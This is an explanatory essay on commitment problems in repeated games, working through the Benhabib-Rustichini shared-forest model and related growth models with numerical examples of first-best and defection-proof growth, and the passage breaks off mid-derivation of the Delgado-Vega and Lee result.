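# Commitment problems in repeated cooperation: why growth that is safe from defection can fall far below the best possible

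## What makes a plan for growth safe from defection?

A commitment problem arises when several parties would all gain from an agreement, but each could later gain more by breaking it. Courts deal with many such problems by penalizing breaches. Where no court or other outsider can do that, the parties have to rely on their own responses to a breach. Economists study how much cooperation this can sustain using the theory of repeated games, in which the same players meet again and again and can respond to what happened earlier.

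When parties build something up together, the growth that rewards cooperation also increases what each could gain by defecting. For example, two partners might own a forest that grows every year if they leave it alone, but either can cut the trees and neither can stop the other in time. If both cut little, the forest grows quickly and leaves them more to cut in later years. But either partner could then fell the whole of that larger forest in a single season. The same problem can arise with a fishery, a joint bank account or the wealth of a country. In *Social Conflict, Growth and Income Distribution*, Benhabib and Rustichini (1991) had in mind organised labour, industrial groups, armies and bureaucracies that can each take part of a nation's income.

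If the partners could rely on each other completely, they would choose the cutting plan that gives the two of them together the most welfare over time, which economists call the first-best. If they cannot, they need a plan under which neither ever gains by defecting, which means breaking the agreement for one's own benefit. The best plan of this kind is the second-best, and defection-proof growth is the growth of the stock along any plan of this kind. Sometimes the first-best is already safe from defection, and the partners give up nothing. We need a few tools to find out when it is not, and they are easier to learn on a game without a forest.

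### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In this example, each gets 4 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 6 and the other gets −1. If they play only once, defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (6 rather than 4, or 0 rather than −1), so both defect and get 0.

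Repetition does not prevent defection if everyone knows which round is the last. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, explains this by reasoning backwards from the last round. Both players defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Both know this in the round before, so they have nothing to protect there either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. The argument only works if the players know which round is the last. Otherwise, they always have something to lose later if cooperation breaks down today.

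The size of this loss depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on a payoff one period later. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year counts as 9 today, and the same payoff in two years counts as 8.1. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission on firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement, gives δ = 1/(1 + R) for a firm that faces no risk and can borrow and lend freely at interest rate R. Rasmusen explains that a game with the same probability of ending after every round behaves like an endless game with discounting. A player with δ = 0.9 who sees a 20 percent chance each year that the partnership dissolves should therefore act as if δ were 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

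Now let both players adopt a trigger strategy: cooperate until someone defects, then switch to a punishment. Here the punishment is to defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating gets

4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 6 today and 0 in every later round, which makes 6 in total. That total is the defection value, what a player gets by grabbing optimally today and bearing the punishment afterwards. Cooperation holds if

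4/(1 − δ) ≥ 6, or equivalently δ ≥ (6 − 4)/(6 − 0) = 1/3.

The inequality is an incentive constraint. It requires that staying with the plan be worth at least as much to a player as the best defection at every date. Every date in this game looks like the first, so checking one is enough. A player stays when δ = 0.5, because staying is worth 8, but defects for 6 when δ = 0.25, because staying is then worth only 5.33.

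The numerator is a defector's one-period gain over cooperating, and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs from defecting and from being punished. Rasmusen uses payoffs of 5 for cooperation, 10 for defection and 0 for punishment, which give a threshold of 1/2. Ivaldi and colleagues get the same figure for two firms that split a market, since a firm that undercuts its rival doubles its profit for one period and then earns nothing. With three firms the threshold rises to 2/3, because each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by undercutting. A threshold of 1/3 is lenient because it corresponds to an interest rate of 200 percent per period, so only very impatient players would fail it. But Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, does not expect AI agents that look just one round ahead to reach equilibria that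 rest on future consequences.

The players must also be willing to carry out the punishment. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires this after every possible history, including the histories that the plan is supposed to prevent. Permanent defection meets this stricter requirement because, once both players expect it, anyone who cooperates alone gets −1 instead of 0.

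Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, generally fails this test. Suppose one player has defected once and the other is due to retaliate. If both keep copying, they take turns exploiting each other, and the retaliator gets 6, −1, 6, −1 and so on, an average of 2.5. If the retaliator lets the defection go instead, they get 4 every round. With these payoffs, any player whose δ is above 0.4 prefers to let it go. The other player can work this out, so the threat to retaliate is not credible.

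Credible threats can still support a great deal of cooperation among patient players. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave strategies by which sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the one-round game. If anyone deviates, all players switch permanently to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibrium, but that his strategies are also subgame-perfect. They show that with two sufficiently patient players, credible threats can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other could hold them to. With three or more players, the result needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those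 who carry out a punishment. Results of this type are called folk theorems because the origins of the idea are unclear.

Under the folk theorem, patient players can sustain full cooperation, but they can also get stuck in permanent defection or almost anything in between, and the theorem doesn't predict which will happen. We can still ask the second-best question, which is how well the players could do under the best of all the safe plans. The theorem also assumes that the game stays the same from round to round, but a game played over a growing forest changes as the forest grows.

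### Growing payoffs and a growing stock

The growth factor of a stock is next period's stock divided by this period's, so a factor of 1.15 means growth of 15 percent. Payoffs can also grow by a factor, so a game with growing payoffs is easy to confuse with one in which the players share a growing stock.

Suppose that only the payoffs grow. Each round the 4 and the 6 are G times what they were the round before, as they might be for two firms in an expanding market. Nothing piles up that a defector could carry off. The defector still gets one round's 6 and then nothing, while staying is worth 4/(1 − δG), provided δG is below 1. The condition for cooperation becomes

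δG ≥ 1/3.

Growth has the same effect here as extra patience. Players with δ = 0.3 cannot sustain cooperation when payoffs stay constant, because cooperating is worth 5.71 and defecting is worth 6. If payoffs grow by 15 percent each round, cooperating is worth 6.11, so they can sustain it. If payoffs instead shrink by a fifth each round, players need a δ of at least 0.42 to cooperate. However, Ivaldi and colleagues note that firms have less to lose from retaliation when new entrants would compete their profits away anyway.

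In the forest, a defector can take the accumulated stock as well as this year's income, so the formula doesn't carry over. Suppose the forest holds 1,000 tonnes of timber and the agreement lets each partner cut 50 tonnes a year. A partner who waits for the other to take 50 and then fells everything else gets 950 tonnes, or 19 times the agreed allowance. If the agreement let each of them cut 200, the same defection would yield 800 tonnes, only 4 times the allowance. The ratio of temptation to reward was fixed at 6 to 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the forest it depends on the partners' own plan and rises as they leave more timber standing.

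These ratios overstate the temptation somewhat, since the 950th tonne is worth less to its owner than the first. If the benefit rises with the square root of the amount, 950 tonnes are worth about 4.4 times as much as 50, and 800 tonnes are worth twice as much as 200. The lightly cut forest is still more tempting, but it also grows faster and will provide larger allowances later, so each partner has more to lose by defecting. Growth therefore increases both the temptation to defect and the reason not to, and no formula as simple as δG ≥ 1/3 determines whether the plan is safe.

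The best raid need not be the biggest, either. After a raid, the partners no longer trust each other, and each tries to cut the remaining trees before the other does. Benhabib and Rustichini observe that this scramble is a credible punishment, because if your partner is about to take everything, you save nothing for next year by holding back and only lose timber now. But a raider who expects the scramble may leave some trees standing, let them grow for a year and then take half in the scramble. Finding the defection value therefore means working out the best division between what the raider takes at once and what the raider leaves for the scramble.

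### The partners' problem in general

Let k(t) be the stock at the start of year t, f(k(t)) the amount it has become by cutting time, and c1(t) and c2(t) the amounts that the two partners take. Let u(c) be the benefit of taking c, which rises with c but ever more slowly. The partners want to

maximise the sum over all years of δ^t × [u(c1(t)) + u(c2(t))],

subject to k(t+1) = f(k(t)) − c1(t) − c2(t), with no stock or amount taken below zero,

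and subject to V1(t) ≥ D1(t) and V2(t) ≥ D2(t) at every date t.

V1(t) is what the first partner gets from date t onwards by staying with the plan, discounted back to t. D1(t) is that partner's defection value at t, given the stock and what the other partner is taking. V2(t) and D2(t) are the same quantities for the second partner. The solution is the second-best with the last line included and the first-best without it.

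A plan has to be safe at every date because a temptation to defect in one year can undo cooperation in earlier years. If a plan is safe for nineteen years but makes raiding the forest tempting in the twentieth, both partners can see the raid coming, and a partner who expects to lose the forest in year twenty has good reason to strip it in year nineteen.

Economists say a setting like this has limited commitment, meaning that a party can break a promise whenever doing so would leave it better off. The problem can arise even without growth. Koeppl (2014), in *Dynamic Contracts*, treats two people who insure each other against bad years, where the one who has just had a good year is tempted to keep the money. He shows that an arrangement can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when it satisfies the constraint at every date, whatever has happened before. Any arrangement that satisfies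 the constraint can be sustained by a trigger strategy that threatens the worst equilibrium. Conversely, no equilibrium can violate the constraint, because a player who would do better by walking away would do so. Benhabib and Rustichini prove a similar result for a shared stock, with the scramble as the threat. The partners can therefore look for the best plan that satisfies the constraint and ignore more elaborate threats, which makes the problem much more manageable.

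Not every obstacle to a deal limits growth in this way. Marcet and Marimon (1992) compared obstacles in a model of an economy that grows with outside finance. With information constraints on borrowing, an efficient system of transfers left investment unchanged and affected only consumption and the distribution of wealth. Enforcement constraints, by contrast, could severely reduce outside finance.

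Partners who both want a bigger forest may agree to cut more of it because this reduces the temptation to raid it. Suppose the first-best has each of them take 50 tonnes and the incentive constraint fails. They cannot make the punishment harsher, because the scramble is already the worst equilibrium, and they cannot make themselves more patient, but they can change the plan. If each takes 60 tonnes, a raider finds 940 left to seize rather than 950, and next year's forest will be smaller as well. The temptation shrinks from the first extra tonne, while the value of staying with the plan falls very little at first. This is because 50 tonnes was the best amount, and a small change from the best amount loses little value, much as a small step off the top of a rounded hill loses little height.

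The first bit of overcutting makes the plan safer from defection with little loss to the partners. Each further bit hurts them more, so they stop as soon as the constraint holds. At that point they are consuming more and investing less than either would like, and their forest grows more slowly, even though nobody has cheated or intends to. If no amount of overcutting short of stripping the forest satisfies the constraint, the only safe plan is the scramble.

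## How far below the first-best can defection-proof growth fall?

The standard theory of economic growth predicts that poor countries will grow faster than rich ones. In *Social Conflict and Growth*, Benhabib and Rustichini (1996) pointed out that poor countries had invested at lower rates and had not grown faster, and they proposed conflict over the distribution of income as a reason. Their 1991 working paper contains a model of such a conflict that we can solve by hand. Two partners jointly own a stock, like the forest, and the extra cutting that keeps them from raiding it can stop its growth completely.

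Each period begins with a stock k, which grows to y = ak before the partners divide it. Benhabib and Rustichini call y output, although it includes the old stock as well as the new growth. Each partner takes the same share L of output, and the remaining (1 − 2L)y becomes the next period's stock. The growth factor is therefore

a(1 − 2L).

A partner who consumes c gets a benefit of c^(1−e)/(1−e), where e lies between 0 and 1. The higher e is, the faster the benefit of an extra tonne falls as consumption rises. In the numerical example, a is 3.3, the discount factor δ is 0.325 and e is 0.5. The benefit is then 2√c, which rises with the square root of consumption, as in the earlier forest example. As before, the forest holds 1,000 tonnes of timber when the partners come to cut it. If they left it alone, it would hold 3,300 tonnes by the next cutting, so a period must be much longer than a year.

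The size of the forest does not affect whether a plan is safe. In a forest four times as large, partners following the plan and a raider would each take four times as much, so the benefits of staying and of defecting would both double. A share that is safe at one date is therefore safe at every date. This result holds because Benhabib and Rustichini leave out any income that does not come from the stock. In their other examples, whether a plan is safe depends on how wealthy the partners are.

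### The first-best share

Suppose that each partner takes one tonne less this period. The two tonnes they leave grow to 2a tonnes by the next cutting, so each of them can then take a extra tonnes without reducing the stock after that. At the first-best, a small exchange of this kind brings no gain. The last tonne consumed has a benefit of c^(−e), so consumption today, c, and consumption next period, c′, must satisfy

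c^(−e) = δa × c′^(−e), or equivalently c′/c = (δa)^(1/e).

Consumption is a fixed share of output, so output has to grow by the same factor. In the example δa is 1.0725 and 1/e is 2, which gives a growth factor of 1.0725² = 1.15. Setting a(1 − 2L) equal to (δa)^(1/e) gives the first-best share:

L = ½ × [1 − δ^(1/e) × a^((1−e)/e)].

This comes to 0.326. Each partner takes 326 tonnes, and the 349 tonnes that they leave grow to 1,150.

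To find out whether this is safe, we need the value of staying with the plan. A partner consumes Ly now, and consumption then changes by the factor a(1 − 2L) every period. The discounted benefits add up in the same way as the payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

V(L) = [(Ly)^(1−e)/(1−e)] ÷ [1 − δ × (a(1 − 2L))^(1−e)].

If we measure timber in thousands of tonnes, so that y = 1, the value of staying at the first-best share is 1.752. We can interpret this number by comparing it with the value of a raid.

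### The best raid

A raider whose partner takes 326 tonnes can divide the other 674 between an amount x to take now and an amount R to leave for the scramble. A tonne left standing grows to a tonnes, and the raider gets half of that. The best division makes the last tonne equally valuable either way:

x^(−e) = δ(a/2) × (aR/2)^(−e).

With e = 0.5 this simplifies to R = δ²(a/2)x, or about 0.174x. The raider takes 574 tonnes and leaves 100, which grow to 330. In the scramble the raider gets 165 of them. In general the raider takes the fraction

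M = 1/[1 + δ^(1/e) × (a/2)^((1−e)/e)]

of what the partner leaves, which is 0.852 here, and the defection value is

D(L) = [((1 − L)y)^(1−e)/(1−e)] × M^(−e).

At the first-best share this is 1.780, so raiding is worth about 1.6 percent more than staying. The raider consumes 574 tonnes, then 165, then nothing, while a partner who stays consumes a growing allowance of 326, 375, 431 tonnes and so on. Raiding is still worth more because, with a discount factor of 0.325, the 431 tonnes two periods away get only about a tenth of the weight of timber today, and later amounts hardly matter.

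### The second-best share

We can now work out how much extra cutting makes the plan safe. Starting from the first-best, each extra percentage point of output that both partners take lowers the defection value by about 0.013, while the value of staying barely moves at first. When each takes 34 percent, staying is worth 1.751 and raiding 1.761. The two values meet at about 1.749. With e = 0.5, the share at which this happens solves

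√L / [1 − δ√(a(1 − 2L))] = √((1 − L)/M),

and it is 0.349. Benhabib and Rustichini prove that the best safe plan that treats the partners equally is always a constant share of this kind, unless the first-best is already safe.

The partners now take 349 tonnes each instead of 326, and the forest no longer grows. The paper prints the growth rate as −0.0015 percent. Solving the equation again gives a share of 0.3487 and a growth factor of about 0.9985, so the stock shrinks by 0.15 percent per period. The printed figure looks like the fraction −0.0015 with a percent sign added by mistake. With either figure, the forest stays about the same size instead of growing by 15 percent per period.

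Bénabou (1996) stresses in *Inequality and Growth* that strikes, riots and coups do not occur in models of this type when everyone knows the payoffs and sees what the others do. A partnership can therefore look peaceful even when the commitment problem has eliminated all of its growth.

Benhabib and Rustichini say they chose the example's parameters to make a stark point, and they acknowledge that it assumes "implausibly high discounting of course." With other parameters, the second-best can grow, but more slowly than the first-best. Slightly more patient partners could sustain the first-best.

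The discounting looks less strange if a period lasts a generation. Over 25 years, a discount factor of 0.325 is about 0.956 per year, and a return of 3.3 means that a forest nobody cuts grows by 4.9 percent per year. First-best growth is then 0.56 percent per year, and second-best growth is almost zero. But this also means that a raider can enjoy the timber for 25 years before the other partner responds, and few real partners would take that long to notice.

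### A milder punishment

The scramble destroys the forest, and partners may be unwilling to go that far over one breach. Benhabib and Rustichini therefore also calculate the best plan when a breach leads to a Markov equilibrium, in which actions depend only on the current stock, not on past behavior. The partners stop coordinating, and each takes the best share given what the other takes.

They still overuse the forest, because neither gets the full return on the timber left standing. A tonne that one partner leaves grows to a tonnes, but the other will take the share L of that growth. Each partner therefore treats the return as a(1 − L) instead of a. Replacing δa with δa(1 − L) in the first-best condition gives

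a(1 − 2L) = [δa(1 − L)]^(1/e).

The solution is a share of 0.447. The partners leave about 107 of the 1,000 tonnes, and the forest shrinks by 65 percent per period.

*Social Fractionalization, Endogenous Property Rights, and Economic Development* (Lindner and Strulik, 2004) uses the same kind of punishment in a model with any number of groups. Lindner and Strulik argue that the threat is credible because the punishment is how groups would behave in equilibrium if they could not cooperate. The scramble is credible for the same reason, but it hurts a raider more.

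If the partners can threaten only the Markov equilibrium, a partner who breaks the first-best plan can still consume afterwards. This raises the value of defecting from 1.780 to 1.828 and nearly triples the gap the partners have to close. They must raise their shares to about 0.414, which shrinks the forest by 43 percent per period. Benhabib and Rustichini also report a contraction of about 43 percent, but the scanned working paper prints the share as 0.435. That share would mean a contraction of 57 percent, so 0.414 is the figure that fits both their equations and their growth rate.

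Partners who threaten each other with a gentler punishment end up with a smaller forest, even though they never carry out the punishment, gentle or harsh. A gentler threat deters defection less, so they have to cut more of the trees themselves to reduce the temptation to defect.

### Growth compared with welfare

These growth rates suggest that the partners would give a great deal for a court that could hold them to the first-best. To check, we can calculate the consumption-equivalent loss, which is the permanent percentage cut in first-best consumption that would hurt as much as moving to the plan in question. Cutting consumption by a fraction x in every period multiplies its value by (1 − x)^(1−e), or √(1 − x) in the example. For the second-best,

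√(1 − x) = 1.74905/1.75218,

which gives x = 0.0036, or 0.36 percent.

Benhabib and Rustichini do not report welfare losses. The table is a new calculation from their equations, using a = 3.3, δ = 0.325 and e = 0.5.

| Plan | Share of output each partner takes | Growth per period | Consumption-equivalent loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First-best | 0.326 | +15% | 0 |
| Second-best, with the scramble as the threat | 0.349 | −0.15% | 0.36% |
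| Best safe plan with the Markov equilibrium as the threat | 0.414 | −43% | 5.4% |
| Markov equilibrium | 0.447 | −65% | 10.7% |
| Both partners grab everything | 0.500 | −100% | 35% |

Moving from the first-best to the second-best eliminates the partners' growth, but it lowers their welfare only as much as a 0.36 percent cut in consumption would if growth continued. Even when a forest loses 43 percent of its timber every period, the loss in welfare is equivalent to only a 5.4 percent cut in consumption.

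When each partner takes one more percentage point of output, investment falls by two points of output, each of which would have grown by a factor of 3.3. Growth therefore falls by 6.6 percentage points, whatever share the partners started from. Welfare barely changes near the first-best share, because that share maximizes it, but it falls more and more steeply further away.

The table gives a rough check on this. The best plan under the Markov threat is about 3.8 times as far from the first-best share as the second-best is. Its growth gap is also 3.8 times as large, but its welfare loss is 15 times as large. That is close to 3.8 squared (about 14.4), the ratio we would expect if the loss grows with the square of the distance.

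The partners also consume the timber they don't invest, so under the second-best each gets 23 tonnes more in the first period than under the first-best. From the next period on, each gets less, starting with 348 tonnes instead of 375. By the partners' own valuation, the early gain offsets about 93 percent of the later losses.

After ten periods a partner would be consuming about 1,320 tonnes under the first-best and 344 under the second-best. But the partners are so impatient that they give consumption that far away a weight of only about 13 in a million. Someone who inherited the forest after ten periods would find it about four times as large under the first-best as under the second-best, and would have good reason to take the lost growth seriously.

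### When the loss is larger

The growth gap overstates the value of enforcement to the players in this example, but not in every example. Lindner and Strulik's model shows how much depends on patience.

In this model, time is continuous and each group's benefit is the logarithm of its consumption. The stock would grow at rate r if nobody consumed anything, and ρ is the discount rate, which is higher when groups are less patient. In the first-best, the groups together consume a fraction ρ of the stock per year, so it grows at rate r − ρ. Without cooperation, each group consumes a fraction ρ per year, as it would if it owned the whole stock. With n groups, growth then falls to r − nρ, which is (n − 1)ρ below the first-best.

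For two groups with a discount rate of 3 percent per year, growth is only 3 percentage points lower without cooperation. Yet their equations imply that the groups would accept a permanent cut of 26 percent in first-best consumption to get cooperation back. With three groups it is 59 percent. These losses are the same for every discount rate, because the general formula is

1 − n × exp(−(n − 1)),

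where exp(z) is the exponential function, e to the power z with e as the usual constant 2.718.

We can also ask what a smaller departure from the first-best costs. Suppose that two groups each consume a fraction h more than they would under the first-best. Growth falls by hρ and the consumption-equivalent loss is

1 − (1 + h) × exp(−h),

which is close to h²/2 when h is small. Consuming 7 percent too much, as the partners in the forest do under the second-best, costs about a quarter of a percent in this model. Welfare is flat near the optimum here as well.

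But the same growth gap requires proportionally more overconsumption from a patient group, because it would otherwise consume only a small part of the stock each year. With a discount rate of 10 percent, a gap of one percentage point means consuming 10 percent too much, which lowers welfare by 0.5 percent. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the same gap means consuming a third too much, which lowers welfare by 4.5 percent. We can therefore infer little about welfare from a growth gap until we know how patient the players are.

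This helps reconcile the table with work that finds large benefits from secure property rights. Strulik and Lindner (1999), in *Property Rights and Growth*, compared economies that differed only in whether they had such rights. In one version of their model, long-run growth without property rights was at most about half the rate with them, because people invested less. Lindner and Strulik (2004), in *Why not Africa?*, compared secure property rights with none at all and also found a considerable gain in both the level and the growth of consumption. The partners in the second-best have no court either, but the threat of the scramble already gives them most of the benefit of secure rights.

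That threat does not always work so well. Bénabou studies a growing version of the prisoner's dilemma in which, as the saving rate increases, welfare also rises to a single peak and then falls. He illustrates the curve with a return of 3, a discount factor of 0.4 and a value of 0.25 for the parameter that corresponds to e. With those values, Benhabib and Rustichini's equations give a much larger loss, even with the harshest punishment.

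Under the first-best, each partner would then take only 154 of the 1,000 tonnes, and the forest would more than double every period. A raider could take 778 tonnes at once, five times the allowance, compared with less than twice the allowance in the original example. The low value of e makes the raid even more attractive, because the benefit of each extra tonne falls slowly as the haul grows, so one large haul is almost as good as the same amount spread over several periods.

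A small adjustment cannot remove a temptation of that size. The partners have to raise their shares to about 0.42 before the plan is safe from defection, and the forest then shrinks by 53 percent per period. The consumption-equivalent loss is about 20 percent, compared with 32 percent if both grab everything. Small departures from the first-best shares would cause little loss, but the partners have to make a large one.

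The welfare loss depends mainly on how far the partners must move from the first-best to make growth safe from defection. In Benhabib and Rustichini's own example, the first-best was only slightly unsafe, and a small change in the share was enough to prevent defection.

### What would a player pay for perfect enforcement?

Suppose a completely reliable court offers to hold both partners to the first-best in return for a fixed percentage of their consumption. If they can already sustain the second-best, each will give up at most 0.36 percent. That is a little over one tonne of the first allowance of 326 tonnes, and the fee would grow with consumption, by 15 percent per period. The partners would refuse a fee of 1 percent, even though accepting it would raise growth from slightly below zero to 15 percent.

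The partners could also give up part of the forest once, at the beginning. Because everything in the model is proportional to the stock, losing 0.36 percent of the forest is as bad for them as losing 0.36 percent of consumption forever. Together they would therefore give up at most 3.6 of their 1,000 tonnes.

Partners who cooperate less well on their own would give up much more to reach the first-best. If they can threaten each other only with the Markov equilibrium, they would give up as much as 54 tonnes. If they are already in the Markov equilibrium, they would give up 107 tonnes, and if they are about to grab everything, they would give up 349. With Bénabou's parameters, even partners who use the harshest threat would give up nearly 200 tonnes.

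The partners may not need a court this strong. In the original example, suppose a court could only confiscate a fixed fraction of everything a raider got, both in the raid and in the scramble afterwards. About 3.1 percent would be enough to make the first-best safe, because it would reduce the value of the raid from 1.780 to 1.752. The court would never collect the fine, since nobody would raid the forest, but the partners would have to believe it could.

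Even a weak court takes resources to run. Benhabib and Rustichini suggest extending their model to include a system of sanctions that takes resources to set up and maintain. In the original example, such a system would benefit the partners only if the total resources it used, discounted to the present, came to less than 3.6 tonnes. *Property Rights, Optimal Public Enforcement, and Growth*, a CESifo working paper, examines a similar choice in an economy that grows by inventing new products. The government can secure growth by employing people to enforce property rights if conditions are favourable enough or enforcement is effective enough. Even then, people may be better off with neither protection nor growth.

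## Does growing richer make cooperation easier or harder?

In the linear model of the forest, the partners' wealth has no effect on whether a plan is safe, because the value of staying and the value of raiding grow in the same proportion. With small changes to the model, growing richer can make cooperation either easier or harder. Benhabib and Rustichini found one case in which partners must be rich before they can grow, and another in which they invest fully while poor but stop too early once they are rich. Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024), in *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*, found a third case in which growth always ends in a permanent fight over shares, however patient the players are.

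### Too poor to grow

Suppose that 25 tonnes of driftwood wash up near the forest every period, and go on doing so even if no trees are left. The partners pool the driftwood with their timber. If k is the forest they left standing last time, in thousands of tonnes, they now have

f(k) = 1.058k + 0.025

to divide. These are the numbers of an example in Benhabib and Rustichini's 1996 article, with a discount factor of 0.95 and e equal to 0.2. First-best growth settles at a little over 2.5 percent per period. Partners who start with 1,200 tonnes or more can sustain it. Partners who start with between 400 and 900 tonnes cannot grow at all under any safe plan.

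The driftwood causes this problem because it makes the punishment for raiding milder. After a scramble the forest is gone, but each partner still collects 12.5 tonnes of driftwood per period. In a forest of 400 tonnes, the first-best allowance starts at only 13.4 tonnes. A raider can therefore seize about 430 tonnes at once and still collect almost as much per period as that starting allowance, though without the growth. In a forest of 1,200 tonnes, the allowance is 26.3 tonnes, more than twice the driftwood. In a very large forest the driftwood matters little, and staying is worth about 16 percent more than raiding.

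With 900 tonnes, following the first-best is worth 1.898 and raiding is worth 1.921. The partners can try the usual remedy of cutting more, but we need to know whether it works before the forest stops growing. Finding the second-best exactly is hard here, because the safe share now changes with the size of the forest. Benhabib and Rustichini avoid the problem by making a generous assumption. They suppose that from the next period on, the partners will get the full first-best value V*, whether or not the first-best is really safe. No actual plan can do better than that. They then look for the smallest amount c that each partner could take today to make even this optimistic plan as good as a raid:

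u(c) + δV*(f(k) − 2c) = D(k, c).

Every safe plan must let the partners take at least this much. If taking it leaves the forest no larger than it is today, the forest can't grow under any safe plan.

In the 900-tonne forest, the partners have 977 tonnes to divide. If each takes 38.6, 900 remain. Even on the optimistic assumption, staying is worth 1.895 and raiding is worth 1.904, so they would have to take still more, and the forest would shrink. With 400 tonnes the gap is wider, with staying worth 1.300 and raiding worth 1.343. Somewhere between 900 and 1,200 tonnes, the partners may be able to overcut for a while as the forest grows slowly, then switch to the first-best once it reaches the safe size.

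The 1991 working paper contains an earlier example with heavier discounting, in which the partners can grow by 7 percent from a stock of 1 but not at all from stocks between 0.1 and 0.4. The paper gives the fixed income as 0.2, but the example's other figures fit only 0.02. The later example matters more because its discount factor of 0.95 shows that the trap doesn't depend on extreme impatience.

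Benhabib and Rustichini also fully solve an example of a trap with a sharp threshold. This example has no driftwood. Each tonne left standing grows to 2.5 tonnes until the forest reaches 1,000 tonnes, and extra trees beyond that add very little. The discount factor is 0.5. Each tonne consumed is worth the same up to 1,000 tonnes per period, and further tonnes are worth little.

Under the first-best, partners with 900 tonnes would take 625 each and have a forest of 1,000 tonnes one period later. They would then take 750 each for ever. Under the second-best, what they do depends on a few tonnes:

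- From 905 tonnes, the forest grows to 908, then 938, then 1,000. The consumption-equivalent loss is about 1 percent.
- From 900 tonnes, each partner takes 1,000 tonnes at once, out of an output of 2,250. The remaining 250 grow to 625, which they split, and the forest is gone. The loss is about 16 percent.

A raider has little use for more than 1,000 tonnes at once and leaves the rest for the scramble, where the other partner gets half of it. Extra wealth therefore adds less to the value of a raid than to the value of staying. Just below the critical size, the partners cannot make growth safe by overcutting a little more, because each extra tonne they take also pushes the next forest further into the range of sizes where cooperation is poor, so their best safe plan is to use the forest up.

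### Rich enough to stop

The second case reverses the effect of wealth. Output is now k^α with α below 1, so each extra tonne left standing adds less than the one before. The benefit of consumption equals the amount consumed, so the partners don't mind taking nothing for several periods if they gain enough later. Benhabib and Rustichini associate this case with the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1982 that organised groups in stable, wealthy societies come to direct their efforts towards redistribution. Benhabib and Rustichini admit that this stretches his idea a bit.

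Take α = 0.975 and δ = 0.97. Under the first-best, the partners cut nothing until one more tonne left standing would only just repay the wait. This happens where

δ × α × k^(α−1) = 1,

which gives a stock of 0.1074, or 107 tonnes. From then on they consume each period's growth and keep the forest at that size.

To see whether they can get that far, suppose that they hold the forest at some size k. Each of them receives half the growth, (k^α − k)/2, in every period. A raider gets this allowance and the whole standing forest k as well. (With these numbers, leaving anything for the scramble is pointless.) The raider then loses all later allowances. Holding the forest at k is therefore safe if

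k ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (k^α − k)/2,

or equivalently if growth per tonne, (k^α − k)/k, is at least 2(1 − δ)/δ. For these partners that is 6.2 percent per period. A forest of 107 tonnes grows by only 5.7 percent, which is too little to protect it. The largest safe forest has 90.6 tonnes, and the second-best stops there.

Full investment is safe from defection while the forest is growing towards the limit. One period earlier, the forest is at least 6 percent smaller, so a raider would get that much less, while the partners lose only 3 percent by waiting one more period. The temptation to raid is therefore weaker when the forest is smaller. Starting from 50 tonnes, the partners would cut nothing for eight periods and reach the limit in the ninth. Under the first-best, they would let the forest grow for another three periods. Their final allowance is 2.8 tonnes instead of 3.1, but they get it sooner,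 so the consumption-equivalent loss from the start is only about 0.6 percent.

This result also depends on the parameters. Benhabib and Rustichini tabulate four pairs of α and δ, and the first-best is safe from defection in two of them. In one of the others, with α = 0.8 and δ = 0.65, the stock stops growing about a third below its first-best size. When returns diminish quickly, first-best growth stops early, while growth per tonne is still high enough to deter a raid. Unlike the trap, the Olson case never rules out growth from a low stock. Growth would eventually end under the first-best too, but in the Olson case it ends at a lower stock.

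### When growth adds a fixed amount

Delgado-Vega and Lee replace the forest with a pie that nobody eats. Two players own shares s and 1 − s of a pie of size π, and in each period both receive their share of its current size as a payoff. They might be firms that share a market or factions that share an organisation. Before each payoff, each player chooses one of two actions:

- Contribute, which adds a fixed amount ω to the pie.
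- Grab, which moves a fixed share κ of the pie from the other player to the grabber.

If both players grab, the grabs cancel out and nothing changes. The pie never shrinks, so contributions are irreversible. A player who grabs in every period never loses any share.

The total payoff is the size of the pie, so the first-best outcome is for both players to contribute forever. Suppose each contribution adds 1, a grab shifts 1/16, and the players start with equal shares of a pie of 0.5. The pie grows by 2 every period under the first-best outcome.

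Now compare the two actions over a single period. If the other player contributes, contributing yields s(π + 2ω) and grabbing yields (s + κ)(π + ω). Contributing is better if

π < (ω/κ)s − ω.

If the other player grabs, the choice is between (s − κ)(π + ω) and sπ, and the condition turns out to be the same. In the example it is π < 16 × ½ − 1 = 7. Players who look only one period ahead therefore take the pie from 0.5 to 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5, and there they stop. At 8.5 a player faces these payoffs:

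| | The other contributes | The other grabs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contribute | 5.25 | 4.16 |
| Grab | 5.34 | 4.25 |

This is a mild prisoner's dilemma. If the four payoffs were the same in every round, a trigger strategy would sustain cooperation at any discount factor above 0.09, so we would expect patient players to get well past 8.5.

Delgado-Vega and Lee prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium follows the one-period comparison, whatever the discount factor, as long as both players start with a positive share. The threshold in the example is therefore still 7, and the pie stops growing at 8.5 whether δ is 0.1 or 0.99.

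The proof first shows that growth must stop somewhere. A player who grabs alone today ends up with (s + κ)(π + ω) and can defend that payoff for ever by continuing to grab. To keep both players from doing this, their joint payoff from cooperating must cover what each could secure alone:

π/(1 − δ) + 2ω/(1 − δ)² ≥ (1 + 2κ)(π + ω)/(1 − δ).

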